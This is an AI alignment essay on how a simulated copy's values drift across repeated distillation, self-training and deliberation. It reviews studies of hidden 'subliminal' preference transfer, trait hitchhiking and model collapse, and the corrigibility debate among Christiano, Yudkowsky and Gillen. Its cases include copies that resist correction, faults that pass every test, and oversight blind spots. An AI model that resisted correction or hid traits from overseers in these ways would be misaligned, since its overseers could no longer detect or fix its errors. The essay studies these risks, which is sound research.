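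So even factual knowledge needs good transmission as well as evidence, but evidence can expose factual errors. If Maria's copy wrongly believes that cattle cannot anticipate pain, experiments on cattle can prove it wrong, and each new experiment moves the copy toward the same truth that Maria is approaching. But if the copy gives a steer's fear too little weight, no experiment will contradict its expectations, because it can know everything about the steer's hormones and still care too little. This suggests that over a long deliberation, factual errors will tend to shrink and errors about values will tend to persist or grow.

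The best counterargument is that an error about Maria's values is a factual error, because Maria is part of the world. A copy that cares too little about the steer makes wrong predictions about her, and somebody can test them by taking her to a slaughterhouse and watching how she reacts. People often revise their values in response to experience, such as when they miss their family more than they expected or feel ashamed of something they had defended. Many moral disagreements also rest on factual ones, so better facts will remove part of the difference in values.

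This is right to the extent that Maria can be consulted, and it is the main reason to keep checking a copy against its original. Factual errors can also go uncorrected. A copy that deliberates inside a simulation encounters simulated cattle, and if the simulation portrays them inaccurately, the copy's mistakes about cattle go uncorrected.

But the copy's sense of having made a moral mistake can't replace Maria's, because it comes from the same machinery that contains the flaw, whereas the real Maria's shame reveals something about her own values. Consistency is also a weak substitute. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model community whose members adjust their principles and judgments until they fit together. Every member was guaranteed to reach a stable position, yet the community rarely settled on a small number of positions. A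 copy and its original could likewise each become fully consistent and still disagree.

The asymmetry therefore depends on how long the original remains available. If Maria lives another fifty years and keeps answering, she can expose errors in the copy's picture of her. After that, the copy can check that picture only against its own reactions.

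## What happens to values when models learn from models?

After Maria's death, later versions of her copy could learn only from her records and earlier versions. Language models increasingly learn in a similar way, because developers use models to write training data and choose which answers a model trains on next. Nobody can measure Maria's values over two centuries, but researchers can install a value in a small language model, train the model on its own answers, and measure the value after every round.

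### A value, a judge and two measurements

The experiment closest to repeated distillation appears in *value dynamics*, a LessWrong post about a five-week course project. Its author fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to prefer risky gambles or to produce insecure code. Each model then went through several rounds of training:

1. The model writes six answers to each prompt.
2. A judge compares each answer with an alternative and keeps the two it prefers.
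3. The model trains on the answers that the judge kept.
4. The author measures the value again, using prompts that play no part in the training.

For gambling, the value is the share of answers that pick the risky option. For insecure code, it is a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure the model's coding habits are by its own description.

The author also measures two properties of each set of six answers. *Spread* is the standard deviation of their value scores, and *agreement* is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. The prediction rule has two parts:

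average of kept answers − average of all six ≈ spread × agreement

value in the next round ≈ average of kept answers

Suppose Maria's copy writes six answers about painless slaughter, scored on a scale where 1 means that the slaughter is wrong. The scores average 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. The judge tends to prefer answers that oppose slaughter, and the agreement between its preferences and the scores is 0.6. The kept answers should then average 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68, and training should move the copy's view to about that score. If all six answers have the same score, the spread is zero and even a very biased judge can't change the copy's view.

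Cattle breeders use the same reasoning. If a farmer breeds only from his heaviest animals, the difference between their average weight and the herd's is the *selection differential*. The *breeder's equation* multiplies this difference by the share that calves inherit to predict the next generation's average. The rule in *value dynamics* assumes that the model inherits all of the difference. Breeders also allow for how strict the selection is. The rule leaves this out, but that changes little, because keeping two answers out of six gives a factor of about 0.95 for bell-shaped scores.

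| Prediction | Average error | Average error if one assumes no change |
|---|---|---|
| Next value, from the kept answers | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| Final value, from first-round measurements | 0.118 | 0.431 |

The first row covers 340 rounds and shows a moderate improvement. The product of spread and agreement also accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set. The second row is more useful to a designer because its forecast needs only first-round measurements. With those measurements held fixed and the rule applied repeatedly, the error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead, partly because most of the change came early and then leveled off. Assuming no change is also an easy forecast to beat when a value moves that far.

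Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement during a run. A judge's agreement depends on the answers it sees, and training keeps changing those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this made some values rise and others fall. The two Marias who met the same arguments in a different order diverged similarly. With random noise of realistic size added to the rule, ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the real final values contained 89 percent. The rule can therefore be used to estimate a reasonable range of outcomes even when it can't be used to predict which one will occur.

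The author also tried changing each quantity. In one run, the answers had become so alike that the value had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the value began to change again. In another run, risk-seeking had been rising, and a judge that always preferred the least risky answer made it fall. Each result comes from a single experiment. The whole project used two small models, short runs and two traits, so the numbers may not hold elsewhere.

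### Traits that nobody selected

A judge can change a value even if it doesn't score answers on that value. Suppose half of the answers from Maria's copy show loyalty to her father, and the judge scores only how clear the reasoning is. If the answers that show loyalty happen to be less clear, training will make them rarer.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this *hitchhiking* and describe it with the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970:

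ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

T is the average level of a trait, s is how strongly one answer shows it, and ω is that answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The first term covers *selection*, meaning that some answers become more common and others rarer. The second covers changes in a given answer's score, and is zero here because a text expresses the same loyalty whichever version of the copy wrote it. If half of the answers are loyal, and a training step multiplies the probability of each loyal answer by 0.9 and of every other answer by 1.1, the covariance is −0.05. Loyalty falls from 50 to 45 percent of answers, although nobody has decided that loyalty was a mistake.

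Soubki and colleagues trained a small model for 100 updates on arithmetic questions with four answer choices, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. A random hint would be right 25 percent of the time, so the model had learned to follow hints that were better than chance, and it kept following them in the test, where they were always wrong. Similarly, if a copy of Maria earns approval by agreeing with a farmer who is usually right about cattle, it could come to defer to him on whether killing cattle is wrong.

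They also tracked 15 internal features of a second model over 20 training updates on school mathematics. Features that went with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that went with wrong answers generally became weaker. Most of this change happened within about five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that. If values behave the same way, someone who checks them only at the end of training will miss the period when they changed.

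The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.98 in the second. But the equation is true by definition, and using it requires the models from both before and after the update. Soubki and colleagues say it accounts for changes but does not forecast them. *Value dynamics* makes a forecast only by assuming that the first round's spread and agreement will last.

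### Retelling and the pull toward a default

Researchers had already applied the theory of iterated learning to language models. In this theory, a chain of learners drifts toward what they expected beforehand. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a chain in which each model learns from the previous model's output, discards hypotheses that fail some task, and produces new data from the most probable one left. The paper shows that the chain ends at a single hypothesis, the one to which the model initially gave the highest probability among those that pass the task.

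This effect is stronger than the drift in the psychologists' main model, because it can turn a mild preference into a unanimous one. Suppose a model's prior gives 60 percent probability to opposing all slaughter and 40 percent to accepting painless slaughter. If learners chose each view in proportion to its probability, 60 percent of chains would end up opposed. If they always chose the likelier view, every chain would eventually be opposed.

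Ren and colleagues tested the theory on a reasoning task with 243 possible rules, and on a game in which models invent words to fit an acronym. The models favored common, short words, and repeated rounds strengthened this preference, though filtering the answers could redirect it. Updating the model's weights amplified the preference more than putting earlier answers in its prompt did, which is a concern for distillation because it works by updating weights. A filter could presumably remove illogical arguments about cattle too, but the model's own preferences would still determine which of the remaining arguments prevailed.

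Retelling experiments show what a model keeps when it shortens a text. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories from five earlier studies with people. ChatGPT summarized each story, then summarized its own summary, and then did so once more, in five chains per study. Like people, it kept more of the details that were negative, social, threatening or consistent with gender stereotypes. It also resolved ambiguous details negatively, so that a man who "takes an old woman's bag" tended to become a thief. Most of the change came in the first step, so these short chains are better evidence of how ChatGPT summarizes than of how changes accumulate.

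Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, the model passed on the parts of a text it selected as important. In the first study, the researchers tracked 26 facts and other details from a short news article about library renovations. An average of 8.8 survived per chain across 100 separate chains, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. Names and the main events lasted better than percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt. Asking the model to rewrite the final text for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details.

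In the paper's other studies, texts that initially differed in certainty, emotion and balance converged on moderate confidence, weak emotion and an analytical structure. When a text contained several arguments, the strong ones survived while weaker but valid ones disappeared. The texts lost morally charged negative emotion in particular, whereas ChatGPT had favored negative details in 2023. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the tasks differed, but a designer can't assume that every model will bias notes in the same direction.

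Leake's chain depends on notes, and an HCH tree depends on summaries. If Maria writes that she felt ashamed when the steer backed away, a model that condenses her notes might record that she observed signs of stress and has some concerns. The next Maria would read an accurate sentence that gives her much less reason to change her mind. She might not notice the loss, because human readers in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study rated the retold texts as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them. This problem is worst if models write the notes. The Marias in Leake's design write their own, but they would probably need software to condense them after the first few dozen weeks.

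### A preference hidden in numbers

A reader can compare a summary with its source. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a kind of transfer that such a comparison would miss, and named it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. A student model trained on the remaining lists sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal.

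Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different weights. In their theory, if the teacher and student start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves its weights in a direction that fits the teacher's. Training on numbers that mean nothing to a reader can therefore also give the student a preference that depends on the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the two models must start out alike, because only then will the student connect the same patterns in the numbers with the same preference as the teacher does.

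Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start greatly helps a student pick up its teacher's preference but isn't necessary. They varied what teacher and student had in common and counted how often the student came to favor the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. None of the comparison students had learned from a biased teacher. Every row below except the last is for small models from the Pythia family.

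| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every comparison student | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the model family | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, there were far more such students than chance would produce. But the effect was usually small without shared starting weights.

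Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a student's weights instead of only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the instructions that precede a conversation. At one adapter size, a student answered "wolf" about 50 percent of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, but only 13 to 20 percent under two others. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, but they used a different and much smaller model. They also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched the lists only in how often each number occurred, and 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in Pythia. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students may also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for one trait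 could miss another.

Iterated amplification would often meet the original condition, because designers would naturally start every round from the same model. If the model that answers Maria's subquestions has a preference she lacks, her later models could pick it up from answers about building costs, and nobody would find it by reading those answers. Designers could instead start each round from an unrelated model, which should weaken the hidden transfer while keeping what the answers openly express, but they would still have to test each new model directly. Almost all of this evidence is about favorite animals and similar preferences, and it comes from one round of teaching, so it doesn't show whether such preferences would build up or fade over ten rounds.

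### When a model's own output replaces the original data

Repeated training on a model's own output causes *model collapse*, in which rare material disappears and the output becomes less varied. Small samples are enough to start this. Suppose one in 1,000 pages of a copy's writing mentions her father's shop, and the next version learns from 2,000 pages. The chance that none of those pages mentions the shop is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in seven. If none does, later versions have nothing to learn about the shop from.

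In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two language models on their own text for ten generations, starting with 50,000 passages. They went back to the original models for each round of fine-tuning, so changes could pass on only through the text. They measured how systematically the form of a sentence followed its meaning. This measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation, which would have looked like improvement if the experiment had stopped there, but it fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the first passages were perfectly regular, it rose briefly from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33.

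Keeping a random 70 percent of the passages in each generation did not prevent the decline, but keeping the best 70 percent did. A separate model picked the best passages by testing how well they conveyed information. There is probably no equivalent filter for values. A judge can check whether a passage lets a reader answer a question about it, but scoring the copy's moral views requires a standard, and the process is meant to find the standard Maria would eventually reach.

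Keeping Maria's own records in the training data is a simpler safeguard. If a tenth of each round's data comes from her, the rest comes from the previous version, and the model adopts the average, L, the factor by which each round multiplies the existing difference, is 0.9. As before, repeated errors of 0.01 then add up to no more than 0.1. This arithmetic assumes that her records cover the question, and they contain almost nothing about her father. Training on them also holds the copy to Maria as she was when she wrote them. By year 150, when the copy is supposed to have changed as she would have, the records would pull it back toward ordering beef.

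### Models that revise their own instructions

All of these experiments change a model by training it or by passing text along a chain, and none lets the model consider what it should become. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes closer. Six models each started with an empty system prompt, drafted new ones and tested them in conversations. They could then adopt a draft and leave a message for the next version, or declare that no further change was needed. Stroganov ran each model three times with no goal, three times with instructions to make itself happier and three with instructions to make itself better.

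Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped revising on their own in every run, while GPT-4o did so in 11 percent of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 revisions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the revisions, even in the longest run, although the wording kept changing.

This is some evidence that repeated self-revision doesn't have to weaken values. But Stroganov measured what the prompts said, and a model can praise honesty in its prompt without being more honest. The models' weights also never changed, so the same model wrote every version and could restore a value that an earlier draft had dropped. And a model whose values survive 100 revisions may not have encountered anything that would change them. The accurate Maria does change her mind about beef, so a copy whose values never changed would not match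 her.

The Price equation helps separate what these experiments measure from what Maria's copies would have to do. For a community of a hundred Marias instead of a set of written answers, the first term describes whose views spread, for instance because the community consults the Marias who argue most clearly. The second describes how each Maria changes her mind. If Marias in an HCH tree choose among their copies' notes, designers could measure spread and agreement in the first few rounds and estimate how that choice will shift the answer, much as *value dynamics* does.

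The second term would contain Maria's ten years without beef. It was zero in Soubki and colleagues' experiments, partly because they measured fixed texts and partly because they froze the model layers they were observing. The values in *value dynamics* were also easier to follow than hers, since each was installed by fine-tuning and could be scored on a single scale. Maria's view of slaughter depends on her father, the farmer and what she saw at the gate. To estimate the second term for her, researchers would need a study of people and their digital twins in the same deliberation, which has not yet been done.

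## Can the process notice and correct its own drift?

Many of the errors in the last two sections persisted because nobody in the chain noticed them or had a reason to fix them. A copy of Maria might do better if it knew it was an imperfect copy and wanted to become a more accurate one. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) argues that an AI with roughly this attitude would tend to improve over time, even if some of its values started out wrong.

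### A copy that wants to be corrected

Christiano calls an AI *corrigible* if it helps the people in charge of it find and fix their mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Obeying an off switch is only a small part of this.

Suppose two copies of Maria both care slightly less about cattle than she does. One wants to protect its own view, so when it helps train its successor, it passes on that view along with any new errors the training adds. The other wants its successor to care about cattle as much as Maria does. It doesn't know exactly how much that is, but it knows she would prefer a better estimate. So it suggests taking her to a slaughterhouse and recording how she reacts, and its successor ends up with a view closer to hers.

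Christiano concludes that corrigible systems start in a broad basin of attraction. Their builders don't have to copy Maria exactly, as long as they get close enough for the copy to want its remaining errors fixed. He compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. The argument depends on five premises:

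- **Maria wants a correctable copy.** Christiano has in mind an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. People generally want such an AI to turn off when they tell it to, and not to lie to them.
- **A rough model of her is enough to predict this.** An AI can be wrong about her views on cattle and still know that she would object to being deceived.
- **The copy passes on her preferences.** If it passes on its own instead, its distortions persist.
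- **No step destroys the attitude itself.** The copy can help manage drift only while it still wants correction.
- **Somebody can find the errors and fix them.** Wanting to get rid of a flaw doesn't reveal where it is.

An AI might also accept correction only because doing so serves long-term values it believes it shares with Maria. Christiano thinks this kind of corrigibility is fragile, because even a slight difference in values could make the AI and Maria adversaries. He wants the AI to care directly about what she prefers now. The basin therefore leads toward the living Maria's current preferences, and toward her eventual conclusions only if she wants help reaching them. Christiano does say that such an AI should help people clarify their preferences.

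He also concedes that corrigibility learned from examples can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it can't be the only protection against such failures.

### Do small imperfections stay small?

In his 2018 challenge to Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person. He asked how quickly this assurance disappears as the imitation becomes less exact, and argued that the answer depends on the kind of error. A copy that differs from Christiano only in being slightly less intelligent would probably be fine. A copy that merely passes for him could still differ in any way that people can't detect. Similarly, testers can easily check that a program solves Rubik's cubes, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals.

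Iterated amplification adds further opportunities for error, because the combined answer can have a flaw that isn't visible in any single copy's work. Suppose each copy of Maria leaves out any consideration that would change its answer by less than 2 percent, which is sensible for a single answer. If her unease about killing would change each of forty answers by 1 percent, all forty copies leave it out. Someone inspecting any one copy would find nothing wrong, but the combined answer would not reflect her unease at all.

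Christiano replied that he had never relied on perfect imitation. His copies could "mess up all over the place" as long as none of them was working toward an unwanted goal. To ensure this, he proposed that a smarter overseer with some access to a copy's thinking check what the copy does, and that overseers also search for situations in which it would behave badly. He said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

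In a later discussion, a participant pointed out that an overseer could be good at finding bad behavior on average but still miss it in the one successor it was about to approve. Christiano answered that the overseer would repeat the search on that successor many times. If each search independently misses a fault one time in ten, three searches will all miss it one time in a thousand. Repetition doesn't help if the overseer has a blind spot that makes every search miss the same fault.

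The dispute is mainly about whether training can preserve the copy's willingness to accept correction at every step. Yudkowsky thinks deference is an unnatural pattern for a capable mind. He compares it to believing that 51 is a prime number while reasoning well about everything else. Such a mind may be possible, but he doubts that training on human examples would produce it, or that the belief would survive large gains in intelligence. Christiano thinks that corrigible behavior is fairly easy to learn and that overseers can keep testing for it. He put the chance that alignment methods would keep working as AI systems grow at more than one in three, and believed Yudkowsky's estimate was below one in ten.

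Even if Christiano is right, a copy could fail to match Maria. A copy that gives a steer's fear slightly too little weight isn't working toward an unwanted goal in his sense, and it could pass both of his checks. It might want to be corrected, but somebody would still have to find the error.

### What testing would miss

The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen doubts that anybody would find the most important errors. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he compares the task to designing a new kind of cargo ship that you can test only on a lake. You soon find and fix leaks and poor balance. But your customer needs a ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no lake test can show whether yours will. To design one that does, you need a theory of how storms and salt water affect ships.

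An AI might face conditions very different from those in its training after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Engineers have no good theory of how training affects behavior under such different conditions. They can train away any bad behavior they see, but this may remove the evidence of a problem and leave its cause in place. A cooperative AI can help look for the cause, but it too would have to guess what it will be like in conditions it has never experienced.

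Maria's testers could correct a copy that reacts wrongly at the slaughterhouse or thinks her father was a schoolteacher, but they couldn't reproduce year 150 in a test. Gillen mentions people who have habits that satisfy their parents, until they examine those habits and decide which to endorse. Maria's loyalty to her father might work this way. A copy could have a shallower loyalty that looks the same until the copy questions it.

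Gillen thinks that relying on this kind of testing is almost certain to fail. He bases this estimate on imagining faults that could pass every test, and he admits that the exercise may exaggerate the danger by rewarding people for thinking of very unlikely faults. He also agrees that fixing each visible fault helps a little. Gillen reports some success in persuading Max Harms, who had proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Harms has since added that an almost corrigible mind might need a completely different design to become fully corrigible, in which case small adjustments would never be enough.

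### "When the time comes, ask people"

Copies would not need to be nearly as accurate if, as Christiano suggested, they only gave an instruction such as "when the time comes, ask people" instead of stating values. Maria's copy would then tell the AI to protect her, keep her options open and ask her when it needs a decision about cattle.

This works despite most of the errors discussed so far, because the copy only has to recognize that it should hand over the question. The copy can underestimate a steer's fear, know nothing about the butcher's shop and drift toward accepting painless slaughter, and the AI will still get its answer from Maria.

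An error about *whom* to ask is much more serious, because asking more questions doesn't fix it when the wrong person answers those too. Suppose the copy decides that the farmer can speak for Maria because he knows more about cattle. If the AI later checks whether it is consulting the right person, it asks the farmer. The same error could occur on a larger scale if "people" is taken to include simulated copies, who might far outnumber living humans.

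The copy also has to ask at the right time and in the right way. If the AI waits until the last herd is gone, Maria can no longer choose to keep small herds on pasture. If it spends a year persuading her before recording her consent, her answer may reflect the AI's preferences more than her own. A rule against manipulation would help, but the AI would need to recognize manipulation, including any kinds the rule's writers didn't foresee.

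Even when everything works, the AI gets the answer Maria would give when it asks, and at present she would accept painless slaughter. So the instruction protects her from her copy's mistakes but not from her own. If a decision can wait, she can ask the AI to hold off while she thinks, and may hand the question to her later self, as in Christiano's 2021 revision, but this doesn't help with urgent decisions.

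### Checking every fifth step

Designers who still want a copy to deliberate could have the original person review its work regularly. In the earlier case, where old differences grow by a tenth and the copy adds a new error of 0.01 at each step, the copy could pause after every fifth step. Maria would read its latest reasons, visit any place they rely on and say where she disagrees, and then the trainers would adjust the copy.

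Just before the first check, the difference is 0.061. If Maria removes four-fifths of it, 0.012 remains. What happens later depends on *why* she missed the rest. The table shows the difference that remains after a check in three cases:

| After step | No checks | She removes four-fifths of the whole difference each time | She never sees a fifth of each new error, but removes everything else | She removes 80 percent, then 60, 40, 20 and finally nothing |
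|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.018 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 40 | Off the scale | 0.018 | 0.89 | Off the scale |

If she misses things at random, later checks catch much of what earlier ones missed, and the difference stays below 0.02 after each check. If she has a permanent blind spot, the errors inside it grow as though nobody were checking. The last column shows what could happen if the copy's reasons become harder for her to follow. All three cases look the same after the first check, so one successful check is weak evidence that checking will keep working.

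An existing difference grows by a factor of about 1.6 over five steps, so each check has to remove more than 38 percent of the total difference to keep it from growing without limit. Designers could check more often, but each check takes some of Maria's time and can only happen while she is alive.

She could also undo changes that the copy was right to make, because she can compare it only with what she is now. The copy may have realized how much its loyalty to its father was affecting its judgment, as she would have realized about herself in time, and she may mistake this for drift and return the copy to its old view. To avoid this, she would have to judge whether the copy's reasons for changing are good, even when she doesn't yet share its conclusion.

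### Other ways to limit drift

| Remedy | How it limits drift | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the original | She corrects the errors she notices | Her time | She shares the blind spot, can't follow the reasons or rejects real growth |
| Let several deliberations judge one another | Runs that went wrong lose influence | Computing power, and possibly harm to simulated people | Most runs go wrong in the same way |
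| Select the first copies carefully | The process starts with smaller errors | Long tests, and fewer kinds of people | The tests miss traits that matter later |
| Stop early | Errors have fewer steps in which to grow | Later insights | Nobody knows when to stop |

A proposal in a LessWrong discussion would consider many possible long deliberations together and let their participants decide which ones are legitimate. If a misaligned AI seized power in one deliberation, for example, participants in the others could reject its result. They could also suggest how to improve a deliberation that was going badly. The proposer doubted that anyone could predict long deliberations well enough without simulating people whose welfare matters, so running many of them might have a moral downside.

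Mutual judgment should work well against rare, obvious disasters, but it works less well when deliberation is path dependent. If six runs oppose slaughter and four accept it when it is painless, each group may regard the other as mistaken. The six win the vote, but this doesn't show that they reasoned better. A flaw that every run inherits from the same copy won't cause any disagreement.

Experiments on panels of language models show a similar problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave model judges true or false background beliefs about scientific topics, had them read a debate, and then let them discuss it. When all seven judges on a panel used the same model, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. When the panels mixed different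 models and personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58 to 64 percent but didn't improve accuracy on the same-model panels. A hundred identical Marias would resemble the same-model panels, so these results support adding copies of other people, even though that makes the answer less Maria's own.

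Careful selection has a similar drawback. Wyeth suggested choosing the first emulations for philosophical competence. That makes sense if the aim is a good future, but it doesn't show what Maria would conclude, because it replaces her with a better philosopher. Designers could instead train ten copies of her and keep the one that does best on tests. This removes bad copies, but the one they keep could still have any fault the tests don't cover.

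Stopping early limits copying errors but gives up the benefit of further thought. Suppose Maria's present view is 0.5 away from her eventual one, and each step of deliberation closes a tenth of the remaining distance. Let copying errors grow as before, and assume the worst case, in which they always point away from her eventual view. After nine steps, 0.19 of the original 0.5 remains and copying errors add 0.14, for a total of 0.33, which is about as close as the process gets. From step 18 on, the copy is further from her eventual view than she was at the start. On these numbers, designers should stop after eight or nine steps, but they would have to know how fast the errors grow, and nobody has measured that.

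### Can the original still judge?

Most of these remedies eventually need a person to judge work that may be longer or stranger than anything she has read. Length is the easier problem, because two models can argue about the answer and point her to the step where they disagree, a method AI safety researchers call *debate*. Debate helps less with an unfamiliar idea, since Maria could read every word of an argument and still lack the years of experience that would make it convincing.

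Carro and colleagues tested debate as part of experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as past plans for supersonic aircraft. The researchers made sure about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading the debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single model argued for one answer and the judges could question it, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

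Debate helped, but the judges still got more than four in ten answers wrong. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent, while further discussion between people added nothing. In a larger sample that included the discussion groups, judges who were at least 85 percent confident after the debate were right 75 percent of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident. A designer could act only on those judgments, but that would leave most questions open.

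The comparison with a single adviser also needs some care, because the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. An adviser who can choose what to argue for might be right much more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which the forms of model assistance tested gave human judges no overall advantage. It also says that its authors knew of no public test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than consulting a frontier model that could choose its own answer.

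Stronger models may make the task harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of oversight in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden faults in computer code. For a given gap in ability, debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Maria's ability stays roughly constant while her copy's may increase, similar to the table column where her checks become less effective.

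All these experiments used questions with known answers. Maria's task is easier in some ways, because nobody can report her reaction to a frightened steer better than she can. But when the copy argues at length that her reaction is a mistake, she is in much the same position as the human judges, except that there is no answer key to show how often she is wrong.

If designers use a model of Maria as the judge, its verdicts may not match hers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges. Higher accuracy helps with checking facts, but a model that judges better than Maria also judges differently from her, so its approval is weak evidence that she would approve. The model may also share the flaws of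 the copy it is checking.

People who supervise AI research could face the same difficulty when models help build their successors. In Gillen's scenario, engineers formally remain in charge because they approve the improvements the AI designs for itself. But an engineer who can't follow the reasons for a change has to rely on the AI's explanation and on tests that may not cover the conditions in which the change matters.
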